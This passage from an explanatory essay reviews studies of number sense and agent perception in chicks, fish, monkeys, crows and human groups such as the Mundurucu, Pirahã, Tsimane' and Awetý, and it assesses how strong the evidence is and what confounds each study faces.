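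A replication in May 2026 found that chicks' choices depended heavily on what they had seen before. Loconsole and colleagues gave two groups of day-old chicks, 35 in each, a choice between five objects and nine. Chicks that had spent a day with seven red balls stayed about 60 seconds longer near the nine during a six-minute test. Chicks that had spent an hour watching pictures with even numbers of shapes stayed about 55 seconds longer near the five. The researchers attributed the second result to symmetry, since nine shapes divide into equal groups and five do not. Both groups could tell the sets apart, but the experiment can't show how, because the researchers chose not to strictly control area and other continuous quantities.

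Chicks do not even always prefer larger groups of companions. Lemaire and colleagues imprinted chicks on either one red cylinder or three, then let them choose between one and three. Males spent 66% of their time near the number they had grown up with, and females had no preference. But when each set had four cylinders, some red and some an unfamiliar blue, both sexes strongly preferred the set with three red ones. The sets were equal in total number and total size, so the chicks were either picking out the familiar red cylinders and comparing their number or amount, or avoiding the blue ones.

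### Fish

Fish often join the larger of two shoals, but this is weak evidence of a sense of number. Bisazza and Santacà (2022) point out in *Zebrafish excel in number discrimination under an operant conditioning paradigm* that fish have frequently chosen at random when researchers equated the shoals' total area and activity.

Zebrafish larvae seem to do better. In *Quantity discrimination in newly hatched zebrafish suggests hardwired numerical abilities*, Lucon-Xiccato, Gatto and colleagues (2023) raised larvae among black vertical bars, which resemble plants, and tested them a week after fertilisation. Of the time the larvae spent at the two displays, they spent 67% near the larger set when choosing between four bars and one, 66% with three and one, and 57% with two and one. In a further test, they preferred four bars to two whether the researchers matched density, area, spread, or both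 area and spread, though the preference was weakest, at 58%, when only the spread matched. The preference didn't depend on the larger set having more black area, and in the first tests it was stronger when the areas were equal.

Lorenzi and colleagues objected that nobody had matched the spatial frequency of the bars. Adam and colleagues then matched it by giving both pictures the same overall mix of coarse and fine detail. This left faint phantom bars in the pictures, and in the first attempt, with one bar against three, the larvae spent 302 of the 360 seconds in the middle of the tank. With softer-edged bars, they spent 112 seconds near six bars and 49 near two, so spatial frequency doesn't explain the preference.

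Spread might explain the larvae's choices. When both pictures had two bars, the larvae preferred the pair that was further apart. Adam and colleagues therefore tested six bars against a widely spaced pair, and the larvae still preferred the six. But by the measurements given for the plain bars, six of them span 4.8 centimetres and the widely spaced pair spans only 3. The earlier study had matched spread but not spatial frequency. Nobody has yet matched both at once in larvae, so a larva that used more than one cue could pass both sets of tests. The two studies also had different results for precision, perhaps because they used different strains. The larvae in the second study could not tell one bar from two or two from four.

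Trained adult zebrafish give much stronger evidence. Bisazza and Santacà rewarded 16 for approaching the larger or the smaller of two groups of dots, and trained 16 others to choose between two circles whose areas differed by the same ratios. The last column of the table applies the formula with w set at 0.5, a value chosen here because it fits the middle rows.

| Dots | Correct, by number | Correct, by area at the same ratio | Formula, w = 0.5 |
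|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 12 | 72% | 73% | 93% |
| 2 against 3 | 72% | 73% | 71% |
| 3 against 4 | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| 4 against 5 | 61% | 68% | 62% |
| 5 against 6 | 54% | 58% | 60% |

The poor score on the easiest task probably reflects learning more than perception. The fish started with three against twelve, and each moved on as soon as it had chosen correctly on 75% of trials over two days, so the average includes many early mistakes. Only fish that had passed the previous task attempted five against six, and none passed it. Scores held steady up to three against four and then declined, which Bisazza and Santacà see as a possible sign of two systems, though they warn that the fixed order of the tasks could be responsible. A single approximate system would produce much the same scores in the middle rows. The area scores also fall as the ratio gets harder, so a ratio limit can't show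 whether an animal is using number or amount.

Controls for features such as area can show whether fish respond to number or only to amount. The zebrafish did equally well however closely the total areas matched, and whether the experimenters had equated density or spread. They also chose correctly when the larger number had slightly less area. Guppies performed about as well overall on the same test in an earlier study. After 1,200 training trials, goldfish reached 90% accuracy at telling 2 from 3 and 10 from 15, and changes in non-numerical features did not affect their performance.

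Archerfish hunt by spitting water at insects above the surface, and they will also spit at a screen, which makes them convenient to test. In *Archerfish number discrimination*, Potrich, Zanon and colleagues (2022) trained eight archerfish to choose between three dots and six, rewarding half of them for choosing three and half for choosing six. They trained another four with two dots against three. The first group reached 82% correct and the second 75%. With new numbers and no reward, they scored 74% and 70%. Fish trained to choose three over six chose two over three, so they had learned to pick the smaller set rather than three dots. The fish applied the same rule to small and large sets, which Potrich and colleagues take as evidence that they have one number system instead of two.

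Accuracy did not depend on which features the experimenters had equated, or on how many of them increased with number. Potrich and colleagues also found no correlation between accuracy and spatial frequency, but this check was weak because each correlation used only six conditions and had to exceed about 0.8 to be significant. The other controls are strong enough that number is still the best explanation.

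### Monkeys, crows and people on the same task

Matching a particular number is harder than choosing the larger set, which requires only a sense of more and less. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) describes a task in which an animal sees a group of dots, waits, and then sees another group. It must respond only if the two groups have the same number of dots. The size, density and arrangement of the dots change between groups. Macaques and carrion crows can learn this task, and so can people when the dots appear too briefly to count.

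Macaques, crows and people mostly confuse the right number with ones close to it, and the range of confusion widens as the numbers grow. They also rule out a number that is too small more easily than one that is too large by the same amount, as the logarithmic version of the model predicts. For numbers from 4 to 30, two macaques and 20 people had the same average Weber fraction, 0.55, and two crows averaged 1.42. The crows' figure may understate their precision, because the wrong answers in their test were far from the right one and the task didn't require fine distinctions. For small numbers, the averages were 0.36 for monkeys and 0.49 for crows. Nieder derives these figures from the point where an animal can tell two numbers apart half the time, so they are not interchangeable with w in the formula above.

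Some of the monkeys and crows also matched numbers of dots that flashed one after another. A sequence of single dots has no density or spread to compare. Sequences with more dots usually last longer, but the researchers varied the timing so that duration was not a reliable guide. Six-month-old human infants can tell 8 sounds from 16 but not from 12, and the same is true when they see dots. They can't be using total visible area to compare the sounds.

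### Do animals use number by choice?

Training shows what an animal can do when only responding to number earns a reward, but not what it does on its own. According to one hypothesis, animals use number only as a last resort, when nothing else distinguishes the sets.

Untrained archerfish seem to fit this. In *Magnitude integration in the Archerfish*, Leibovich-Raveh, Raveh and colleagues (2021) rewarded archerfish whichever of two groups of dots they chose. As Potrich and colleagues describe the results, the fish tended to choose the group with fewer dots when it was larger on the other measures, such as area, and the group with more dots when it was larger on every measure. The same species therefore chooses by number or by amount, depending on what the task rewards.

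In a version of the apple test, monkeys chose three pieces over a single piece with the same total volume, and horses likewise chose the larger number when the volumes were equal. Rugani and colleagues present the monkeys' choice as a sign that number mattered more to them than volume, but an animal that used number only to break ties in volume would have made the same choice. A better test would offer three small pieces against one piece larger than all three together.

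The chicks that found food behind pictures are harder to reconcile with the last-resort hypothesis. Nobody rewarded them for a choice during the test, and they had learned the number of shapes just by living with the pictures. But the pictures had been designed so that size, colour and form did not show where the food was, and a farmyard rarely makes all those cues useless at once.

Animals may also represent something more general than number or amount. Bisazza and Santacà took the zebrafish they had trained to choose the larger or smaller number of dots and let them choose between a larger and a smaller circle, without a reward. The fish applied the rule they had learned to the circles in 66% of first choices. Fish trained on circles applied their rule to dots 63% of the time. Zebrafish may have separate measures of number and area and a general rule, such as "take the larger", that works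 with either. Or they may have a single scale of magnitude that both number and area feed into. In that case, zebrafish most clearly share with people a sense of more and less, and they can separate number from it when a task requires them to.

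## Do animals represent agents, or only react to signs of life?

An animal watching a dog run around a fence to reach a ball might notice the dog because it started moving with nothing pushing it, which would be a reaction to an animacy cue. It might take the ball to be the dog's goal, and so expect the dog to run straight to the ball if someone removed the fence. Or it might attribute a mental state to the dog, and expect the dog to search where it last saw the ball, even after someone has moved the ball. The word "agency" covers all of these, but an animal could react to animacy cues without having any idea of goals or beliefs. Newly hatched chicks and young zebrafish do react to such cues. The evidence for goal attribution comes mainly from monkeys and apes, and researchers disagree about which of them, if any, attribute beliefs.

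### What would show each ability

*When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) reviews the animacy cues that make even a plain moving shape seem alive to people. These include starting to move, changing speed and swerving round a barrier without being touched, as if the shape had its own source of energy. To test whether an animal responds to one of these cues, experimenters show it two displays that differ only in that cue and record which one it approaches or watches. A preference shows that the animal can detect the cue, but not that it expects anything of the object, since an automatic door also responds to people's movement without expecting anything of them.

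A test for goal attribution needs a situation in which the goal and the earlier movement lead to different predictions. *Do Domestic Dogs Understand Human Actions as Goal-Directed?* describes a well-known test by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, in which five-month-old infants repeatedly watched a person reach for one of two objects. The objects then swapped places. The infants looked longer when the person reached to the old place for the other object than when she reached to the new place for the original object. If they had remembered only the movement, the reach to the new place should have surprised them more.

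Another test removes a barrier, as in the experiment in which 3-month-olds saw a hand reach over one. In a version with plain shapes, an animated ball jumps over a wall to reach a second ball. According to *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, nine-month-olds take reaching the second ball to be the goal if the jump was an efficient way to get there, so they should expect a straight path once the wall is gone. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* describes a useful control in which the agent ends up in the same place but takes a much wider detour than the wall requires, so its path is not efficient.

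The usual test of whether an observer attributes mental states to others involves a false belief. A person sees a toy go into one box and leaves, and someone then moves the toy to another box. An observer who attributes a belief to the person should expect her to go to the first box. The belief has to be false because otherwise the observer could predict her actions just by knowing where the toy is. In a version that Torabian and Grossman describe, 15-month-olds looked longer when the returning actor reached for the box that now held the toy.

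### What newly hatched chicks prefer

*Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* (Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues, 2023) summarises several preferences for lifelike movement that chicks and newborn babies share. Both are drawn to objects that start moving or change speed by themselves. Both also prefer biological motion, the way a body with a skeleton moves, even when they see only a few dots of light at the joints. Chicks tend to line themselves up with the direction a hen made of such dots is walking, but not if the hen is upside down.

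Upward movement is another cue that something is alive, since lifeless things mostly fall. In *A spontaneous gravity prior*, Bliss, Vasas and colleagues (2023) hatched chicks in darkness and gave each one 20 minutes between two screens, one showing a red circle moving up and the other a red circle moving down. The median preference for the rising circle was 60.5% among 55 chicks when the circles accelerated, and 63.2% among 51 others when they moved at a constant speed. When the other screen was blank, nearly all the chicks went to the falling circle, so they weren't avoiding it. The preference for upward movement is modest, but it doesn't depend on having seen anything move before.

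In *Neural correlates of innate preference for upward motion*, Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2026) recorded from 213 neurons in two chicks while discs moved up or down a screen. The neurons were in a part of the forebrain that combines information from several senses. Forty of them, or 19%, responded differently to the two directions, and 31 of those responded more strongly to upward motion. The chicks raised their heads when a disc rose, even if it was green, the colour that never brought food. They did not lower their heads when a disc fell, so they were not just following the discs. The activity of the direction-sensitive neurons predicted the chicks' head movements.

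This is weak evidence for a detector of living things. The chicks were at least eight days old and had lived in ordinary light, so experience could have shaped some of the neurons' tuning. Earlier recordings from pigeons, owls and crows found a bias towards downward motion, and the crow recordings came from the same part of the brain. If an upward bias served to detect living things, we would expect crows to have it too, because a rising object is as likely to be alive for a crow as for a chick. Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest that the difference may come from chickens' life on the ground, or from the other birds' age and training. They also tested only two directions, and state that their findings are not evidence of animacy processing in general.

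Animals usually travel head first, and infants of six or seven months expect an unfamiliar creature to keep the same end in front. Inexperienced chicks did not show the expected preference for this kind of movement. Rosa-Salva and colleagues showed 200 of them two red shapes, each with a white mark at one end, moving along a U-shaped path. One shape kept the same end in front, and the other switched ends halfway. Males divided their time equally between the two, but females spent only 37% of theirs near the consistent shape, so they somewhat preferred the one that moved less like an animal. The researchers wondered whether the switching shape moved like a walking foot, but turning the displays upside down, which usually disrupts the perception of biological motion, made no reliable difference.

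Rosa-Salva and colleagues offer a more speculative explanation, that chicks expect animals to move front-first and approach any that don't to inspect them. Chicks do favour odd movement when foraging, preferring to peck at insect-like shapes that move sideways. But if approaching the lifelike display counts as recognition and approaching the other counts as surprise, almost any preference would fit the explanation. The researchers acknowledge the need to specify what makes chicks switch between the two responses.

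None of these displays has an obvious goal, but chasing does. In an earlier experiment that Rosa-Salva and colleagues mention, chicks preferred discs that reacted to each other unpredictably over discs that gathered together or engaged in a form of chasing. The chicks may still have noticed the chase, but they gave no sign of being drawn to it.

The closest thing to a social preference comes from *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion* (Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues, 2024). Given a choice between two point-light hens walking face to face and two walking back to back, 240 inexperienced chicks differed by sex. Females spent slightly more time near the facing pair, while males had no preference. Zanon and colleagues interpret this as an inborn sensitivity to social interaction, but they point out that chicks tend to align themselves with a point-light hen's direction of movement.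 Aligning with either facing hen would take a chick towards the pair, while aligning with either of the others would take it away, so a chick could end up near the facing hens without recognising that they were interacting.

### Does a circuit triggered by a moving dot represent a fish?

Young zebrafish swim in short bursts, a little more than one a second. In *Visual recognition of social signals by a tectothalamic neural circuit*, Kappel, Förster and colleagues (2022) projected black dots beneath three-week-old fish. All the dots had the same average speed, but some moved smoothly and others jumped forward every two-thirds of a second. The jumping dots strongly attracted the fish, while the smooth ones had no reliable effect.

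The researchers then traced the response through the brain. Signals from the eye reach the optic tectum, the main visual area of a fish's midbrain, and then a cluster of neurons in the thalamus. This cluster connects to areas that probably regulate social behaviour. Its neurons responded most to a dot that moved about 1.2 times a second at roughly the speed of a young fish, and barely responded to smooth motion at any speed. They also did not respond to movement of the whole scene, which is what a fish sees when it swims. They were present a week after fertilisation, before zebrafish begin to shoal, and developed even in larvae raised alone.

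Destroying cells in the tectum reduced the number of these thalamic neurons from an average of 94 per fish to four. The fish lost most of their attraction to the dots and were much less attracted to real companions. Destroying the thalamic cluster with a laser also reduced their attraction to the dots. In both cases the fish still kept their distance from a dot that came too close and fled from a dark disc that expanded as if about to hit them.

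A dot can trigger this circuit, but that doesn't settle whether the circuit represents an agent, because people can also see agents in moving triangles. The neurons do track something hidden in a limited sense, since a fish's eye receives only patterns of light, and a small thing in a river that moves forward in bursts at the right speed is usually another fish. But a representation of another fish should be useful for more than one purpose. The damaged fish avoided neighbours that no longer attracted them, so approach and avoidance don't seem to rely on one shared variable for "fish nearby". The experiments also never required a fish to predict what the dot would do next. On this evidence the circuit is a detector of fish-like motion, more like the sensor above the shop door than an observer who expects the dog to take the shorter path.

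Zebrafish respond to shape as well as movement. In *Perceptual mechanisms of social affiliation in zebrafish* (Nunes, Carreira and colleagues, 2020), zebrafish preferred a dot that moved like a zebrafish to one that did not, and a still picture of a fish to a still dot. Given a choice between a dot that moved like a fish and a fish shape that did not, they spent about equal time near each.

The simpler cues that attract chicks had weak effects on zebrafish. Twelve zebrafish did not reliably prefer a dot that changed speed to one that moved steadily (p = 0.38), and 14 did not reliably prefer a dot that started from rest (p = 0.13). Speed changes did make a difference when the moving object was a picture of a fish. Nunes and colleagues describe these results as a moderate preference for the simpler cues, which overstates the results with dots. Zebrafish may still prefer these cues, though.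 Rosa-Salva and colleagues calculated that they needed about 100 chicks to detect preferences of the size they usually see, so tests with about a dozen fish could easily have missed a similar preference.

Evidence that zebrafish prefer upright to inverted motion is also mixed. *Gravity-Dependent Animacy Perception in Zebrafish* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) used films of six dots that followed points along the body of a swimming fish, flipped vertically for the inverted version. When 24 zebrafish could see both films at once, they spent more time near the upright one than they had spent there before the films began. The inverted film produced no such increase, but the direct comparison between the two films was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). In another experiment, each fish saw only one film. Both films attracted the fish at first, and fish shown the upright film turned towards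 it more than they had turned towards that side beforehand.

The direct comparison doesn't support Ma and colleagues' description of this effect as robust, and earlier studies with ordinary videos found that fish were about equally attracted to upright and upside-down companions. It is also unclear what cue the fish would be using. Ma and colleagues point to vertical acceleration, but upward and downward accelerations differed by less than 2% in the recordings they used, which other researchers had made of three fish. The speeds differed more, with the fish swimming up about a fifth slower than they swam down.

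### Goals in apes and monkeys

Torabian and Grossman describe an experiment in which Claudia Uller gave infant chimpanzees the barrier test. The chimpanzees watched a rectangle travel in an arc over a barrier to reach a circle. After the barrier was removed, they looked longer when the rectangle repeated the arc than when it went straight to the circle. If they had only been interested in novelty, they would have looked longer at the straight path, because they had already seen the arc. Schafroth, Basile and colleagues (2021), in *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes*, suggest that the chimpanzees may have understood something about how the objects relate in space without attributing an intention to the rectangle. That is possible, but the chimpanzees would still have needed to relate the path to the barrier and the end point, which is much of what representing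 a goal involves.

Chimpanzees also use goals to predict what people will do. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a person sat feeding a chimpanzee some metres from a second bucket of food. When the person stood up and turned towards the bucket, the chimpanzee usually rushed there ahead of them. But if a walkie-talkie had just called from that direction, or someone had thrown the person a clipboard that landed short, the chimpanzee stayed where it was for longer. The person's movement was the same in every case, so the chimpanzees were not responding to the movement alone. The call or the clipboard could have distracted them, but they would also behave this way if they could work out why the person was getting up.

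Some monkeys pass a similar test with people. In another experiment that Torabian and Grossman describe, a person touched one of two containers with his elbow. Rhesus macaques favoured that container when his hands were full and using an elbow made sense, but not when his hands were free. Chimpanzees and tamarins (small South American monkeys) did the same. An animal that merely associated the touched container with food would have favoured it in both cases.

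Marmosets, another South American group, seem to be selective about what can have a goal. In two studies summarised by Schafroth and colleagues, marmosets looked longer when another marmoset, or a robot made to look like one, acted against its apparent goal, but not when a black box did. Human infants are less selective. By about three months, they seem to attribute a goal to a box that moves by itself and keeps approaching a cone. If marmosets and people share a variable for goals, they apparently apply it to different sets of things. Two learners could therefore agree about what monkeys want but disagree about whether a box wants anything. However, the marmosets may just have found the box uninteresting.

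Atsumi, Koda and Masataka (2017), in *Goal attribution to inanimate moving objects by Japanese macaques (Macaca fuscata)*, found stronger evidence using plain shapes, but only after extensive training. Macaques earned sweet potato by touching the screen when one dot chased another and not touching it when the dots moved at random. They needed between 23 and 61 sessions of 100 trials to reach 80% accuracy. Two of them then saw new films in which the correlation between the dots' paths varied. They responded more often than chance at a correlation of 0.8, less often than chance at 0.4 and below, and at chance when the correlation was a perfect 1.0. Eight people showed much the same pattern. Since people find perfectly synchronised dots less lifelike, Atsumi and colleagues argued that the monkeys were seeing a chase and not just measuring how closely the paths matched.

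However, the chases in training all had correlations between 0.90 and 0.95, so a monkey that had learned what those films looked like would also respond most to similar films and be less sure about perfectly matched paths. In a second experiment, three macaques chose chases more often than films in which the dots stayed equally close but moved haphazardly. Closeness alone therefore can't explain their choices, although at least one monkey also responded above chance to the haphazard films, which people tended to reject. The macaques had learned to recognise a complex pattern of movement, but the experiments didn't test what they expected the chaser to do if something blocked its way.

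A larger study, *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (Schwob, Bettle and colleagues, 2025), tested 97 untrained, free-ranging Barbary and rhesus macaques on Woodward's switched-objects task, with a person doing the reaching. The monkeys looked for an average of 2.99 seconds when she reached for a different object and 2.79 seconds when she reached for the original one. The difference was reliable only when the researchers pooled the two species and allowed for the monkeys' greater interest in one of the pairs of objects. It is in the predicted direction, but such a small effect in nearly 100 animals is a reason to be more cautious about the cruder successes of three trained macaques.

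### Minds in monkeys and in moving triangles

In the 1940s the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people who watched a short film of moving geometric shapes described it as a story about characters. In similar later films, two triangles either drift at random, interact simply, for example by chasing, or behave as if one were reacting to the other's state of mind, for example by coaxing it out of hiding. People look longest at each spot in the films about minds, and longer pauses are associated with seeing more intention.

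Schafroth and colleagues showed 12 of these films to six rhesus monkeys and found no such pattern. The monkeys' pauses were longest for the simple interactions, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much the triangles moved. The length of the monkeys' pauses on each film wasn't reliably related to the length of people's pauses. The monkeys watched only 30% of the time, whereas monkeys in the same laboratory usually watch videos of food, predators or other monkeys 60 to 80% of the time. The films also portray human behaviour such as mocking and seduction, which may mean nothing to a macaque. The result is good evidence that monkeys don't spontaneously attribute minds to triangles, but it is little evidence about whether they attribute minds to other monkeys.

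The results for marmosets were more complicated. Dureux, Zanini and colleagues (2023), in *Gaze patterns and brain activations in humans and marmosets*, found that the gaze of 11 marmosets paused for an average of 220 to 236 milliseconds whatever the type of film, while people's average rose from about 300 to 433 milliseconds for the films about minds. But the marmosets spent more of their time looking at the larger triangle in those films. In six marmosets, widespread areas of the brain were also more active during films about minds than during random movement, as were many of the corresponding areas in people.

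Dureux and colleagues conclude that marmosets process the films about minds differently from the others. That seems right, but the difference need not concern minds. The areas that were more active during these films included the first stage of visual processing in the cortex and areas that respond to motion, so the way the triangles moved could account for some of the result. The marmosets' gaze also did not distinguish simple interactions, such as a chase, from random drifting, and an animal that saw minds in the triangles would probably recognize a chase too.

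Tests with people and animals give monkeys a better chance to show that they represent agents. Schafroth and colleagues note that macaques prefer to steal from someone who is unaware of them. Schwob and colleagues also had their macaques watch a person see a piece of fruit move into one of two boxes. The monkeys looked for 4.0 seconds when she reached into the empty box and 2.9 seconds when she reached into the one with the fruit, a much clearer difference than in the test of goals. The researchers take this as evidence that the monkeys attributed knowledge to her. But the monkeys had seen the fruit too, and could have expected her to reach for it without considering what she knew. Ruling this out would require a test in which the person did not see where the fruit went.

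Researchers disagree about whether apes and monkeys can represent another's false belief. Torabian and Grossman describe an experiment in which chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans saw an object move from one box to another while a person was away. When he returned, they looked mostly at the box where he had last seen it. Japanese macaques did the same in a similar test, but stopped when researchers temporarily silenced part of the front of their brains, though they could still follow movement normally. Schafroth and colleagues, however, report that monkeys fail most tests of false belief and that the evidence from apes is mixed. Schwob and colleagues hold that there is currently no evidence that macaques can represent false beliefs. A simpler explanation for even the successful results is that the animals had learned that people look for things where they last saw them, and used this rule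 without representing a belief.

Of the three abilities, only reacting to animacy cues is well established in birds, fish and primates. There is good evidence that apes attribute goals and some evidence that monkeys do, mostly when the agent is a person or another monkey. Experiments on chicks and fish have mainly measured which display an animal approaches, which doesn't show whether it expects the object to take a shorter path once a barrier is gone. It is doubtful that monkeys attribute false beliefs, and disputed whether apes do. For agents, then, the first premise of the argument from animal minds holds across distant species only if "agent" means something that moves as if it were alive.

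## What do isolated human groups share?

Agreement between human groups can rule out schooling, writing or number words as the source of a concept. It can't rule out inheritance, because all people share one biology, or learning from things that every childhood contains, such as solid objects and other people. If groups end up with different concepts despite having the same kind of brain and living among similar things, then brain and world together do not determine which concept a person will use.

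The groups in these studies vary in how isolated they are. Some of the Mundurucu of Brazil speak Portuguese, and many Shuar adults in Ecuador have visited towns and seen television. Most of the groups also live in or near the Amazon basin, so the evidence covers less human variety than the number of groups suggests.

### Large numbers without words for them

The Mundurucu language has number words only up to five. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, tested 55 Mundurucu speakers, from small children to the elderly, and ten French speakers. When the Mundurucu described groups of dots, they rarely counted and used their number words loosely. The word for five, which means roughly "a handful", also served for six to nine dots, and people used it on only 28% of the trials with five dots.

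The Mundurucu can compare groups of 20 to 80 dots even though they have no words for numbers that large, which suggests that people don't think about numbers only through words. When asked to point to the larger of two groups, even the youngest children were right on 70.5% of trials. Accuracy depended on the ratio between the groups, as it did for the French participants, and the Weber fraction was 0.17 for the Mundurucu and 0.12 for the French. Mundurucu who spoke Portuguese or had some schooling did no better than those who had neither.

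Participants scored 88% when the two groups of dots matched in features such as dot size, and 76% when the groups matched in features such as total brightness. Amount may therefore have helped them, but no single measure of amount explains their choices.

The Mundurucu could also add. In one task, two sets of dots went into a can one after the other, and participants judged whether the total was larger or smaller than a third set. Every age and language group was right on at least 80% of trials. Participants still did better than chance when both hidden sets were smaller than the third, so they weren't just comparing one hidden set with the third.

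The Mundurucu and Western adults even space numbers in partly the same way. According to *Log or linear?*, the Mundurucu placed numbers on a line logarithmically, so that equal ratios took up equal distances. On such a line from 1 to 10, the middle is close to 3. Western adults spaced small numbers and written numerals evenly, but used logarithmic spacing for groups of items when the task discouraged counting. Their culture seems to have given them an even scale without removing the logarithmic one.

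### Exact numbers above three or four

Approximation is much less accurate than counting for larger numbers. Pica and colleagues showed Mundurucu and French participants a group of up to eight dots, removed some, and asked whether none, one or two remained. The Mundurucu were nearly always right when the group started with fewer than four dots. When it started with eight, they were right on 49.6% of trials, compared with 33% for guessing. The French participants were hardly less accurate with larger groups.

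The approximate number system would produce a decline of this kind. With a Weber fraction of 0.17, estimates of six items have a standard deviation of about one, so only about 38% of them are closer to six than to any other whole number. For three items, the figure is 67%. The Mundurucu did better than this with the smallest groups of dots, perhaps because the object-file system tracked each dot, or because they used their number words.

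*Numerical Cognition Without Words* (Gordon, 2004) studied the Pirahã, a Brazilian group of fewer than 200 hunter-gatherers. It tested seven people, but most of the data came from four men. Gordon laid out batteries or nuts and asked them to make a line with the same number of batteries. They were fairly accurate up to two or three. With larger numbers, they were right about 75% of the time in the simplest version, and their accuracy sometimes fell to zero in harder ones. The spread of their answers was about 0.15 times the number, similar to the spread for college students who estimate. Gordon concluded that speakers of a language without number words cannot represent exact numbers much above three.

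The mistakes in the simplest version are the most surprising, because putting one battery opposite another requires no memory or counting. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) repeated the tasks with 14 Pirahã adults, who matched spools of thread with balloons.

| How the spools appeared | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| In an even line, in view | 54 of 56 |
| In an uneven line, in view | 50 of 56 |
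| In a line pointing away from the person | 24 of 56 |
| In a line, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 |

The near-perfect scores in the first row suggest that the Pirahã knew that one extra balloon would spoil the match. But as Frank and colleagues point out, a person can succeed by putting a balloon beside each spool without representing how many there are. The Pirahã may therefore have the idea of an exact match without the idea of exactly seven. They also don't seem to have a word for exactly one. When the researchers added spools one at a time, people used the supposed word for "one" only for a single spool, but when the researchers started with ten spools and took some away, some used it for as many as six.

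Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's batteries rolled around on an uneven surface. MIT's *The relationship between culture and cognition / language* suggests that Gordon's participants may instead have thought a rough match would do. Gordon argued that they understood the task because their average answers were almost exactly right, but people deliberately matching roughly would also be right on average. The question remains open. In a later retest by other researchers, Pirahã speakers again failed to match more than three objects consistently, even with everything in view.

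The Pirahã differ from people in Boston or Paris in many ways besides their number words, so comparing these groups can't isolate the effect of the words. *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi, 2022) instead compares people within one group, the Tsimane' of Bolivia. The Tsimane' language can express large numbers, but some adults count only to about 20 while others pass 40. The researchers gave 30 adults a matching task and estimated the number at which each switched from exact to approximate matching. That number was limited by how high the person could count.

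This is the best evidence that exact number depends on a cultural tool, though it doesn't prove that counting is the cause. Nobody assigned people to learn more number words, and those who count higher may also have had more schooling or more practice with exact quantities. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* (Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2022) reports that how well Tsimane' children counted was related to their schooling. Tsimane' children start to learn what "one" means at about five or six, compared with two or three in the United States, but both groups learn the meanings of the first few number words in the same order.

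Number words alone are not enough, either. The children could often recite numbers for which they could not hand over the right number of tokens, and the Mundurucu have words for four and five but do not use them for exact quantities. Pica and colleagues suspect that the key is a counting routine, which pairs each object with the next item in a fixed list. The items need not be words. Gibson told Medical Xpress (2022) that fingers could work, as long as a person has a separate way of representing the number.

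### A count that stops at twenty

The Awetý, a Brazilian community of about 365 people, count with both words and fingers. The only earlier published description of their number system said that they counted to five or ten, with little consistency above five. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Sabino, a linguist and native speaker, reports a shared system of exactly 20 terms. The terms follow a route across the body. The term for six refers to crossing to the other hand, the term for ten to completing the hands, and the term for 20 to completing the feet. Everyone who took the counting test reached 20 without hesitation and stopped there.

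Twelve Awetý speakers also took tests with numbers up to 20. They were right on about 95 to 97% of trials when they matched blocks in view, and on 97% when they pointed to the answer to a subtraction. When they heard a series of knocks and then had to lay out the same number of blocks, they scored 92% with the numbers in ascending order and 88% in random order. This test required them to remember an exact number and transfer it from sound to sight, the kind of task the Pirahã find hard.

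Twelve speakers of Brazilian Portuguese scored slightly higher on the tests that both groups took. None of the differences was statistically reliable, but with so few people the study could easily have missed a modest one. The Awetý words may not be the only reason for the Awetý participants' high scores, because all of them spoke at least one other language, some knew Portuguese numbers, and some had attended local schools. The most useful test would have used 21 or more blocks, because people who can count only to 20 should become less exact there if the Tsimane' result holds generally. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues didn't test numbers that high.

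The Awetý study shows the risk of inferring what people can count from a thin description of their language, but some languages do have no fixed set of counting words. Zariquiey, Núñez and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 speakers of seven related languages in Peru for *Making up numbers in Pano languages*. These languages have established words for roughly "single" and "pair", but speakers improvised expressions for the numbers from three to ten. The expressions varied between speakers, and the same speaker did not always use the same one for a given number. In most of the languages, the expression for "five" involved the word for a hand, but speakers of one language built it from two pairs and a single.

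These results fit the natural abstraction hypothesis less neatly than the ones on approximate number. An exact count is an excellent summary because it is compact, stays the same when things move, and applies equally to objects and sounds. If being a good summary were enough for people to find a variable, every community should have exact numbers well above four. A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably reply that communities that do count arrive at the same whole numbers, and that the others have had little need to count. But this reply makes convergence depend on learners' needs and tools as well as on the structure of the world. Some of the agreement also reflects the number of fingers people have, as in the use of "hand" for five among the Mundurucu and in most of the Pano languages.

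### Objects behind the numbers

Researchers have done much less to test how people in these groups think about objects, but the number tasks provide some indirect evidence. Gordon put nuts into a can, took them out one at a time, and asked after each whether any were left. The question makes sense only to someone who expects the hidden nuts to still be there. The Mundurucu who added two groups of dots in a can were also keeping track of dots they could no longer see.

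Hunters almost certainly expect an animal behind a bush to continue to exist, so testing object permanence alone would add little. The characteristic limits of the object system would be more informative. People in both groups were accurate up to about three items, the usual limit of the object-file system, and became less exact after that. But this only shows how many objects they can track. A fuller test would check whether adults in these groups, like infants, rely more on an object's path than on its looks when they follow hidden objects. The number studies did not test this.

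### Chases and walking figures

The evidence of agreement about agents comes from simple moving displays. *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone* (Barrett, Todd and colleagues, 2005) compared Germans with the Shuar, who hunt and grow crops in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The researchers chose two peoples with very different cultures and technology so that watching the same television could not easily explain any agreement.

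Pairs of people in Berlin made the displays by using computer mice to steer two arrowheads around a screen. The researchers told them to chase, follow, fight, play, court, or guard and invade, and paid them when a third person guessed the activity correctly. The researchers kept the four clearest examples of each activity. Twelve German adults who chose among all six activities were right 75% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. Courting was among the easiest to identify, at 85%.

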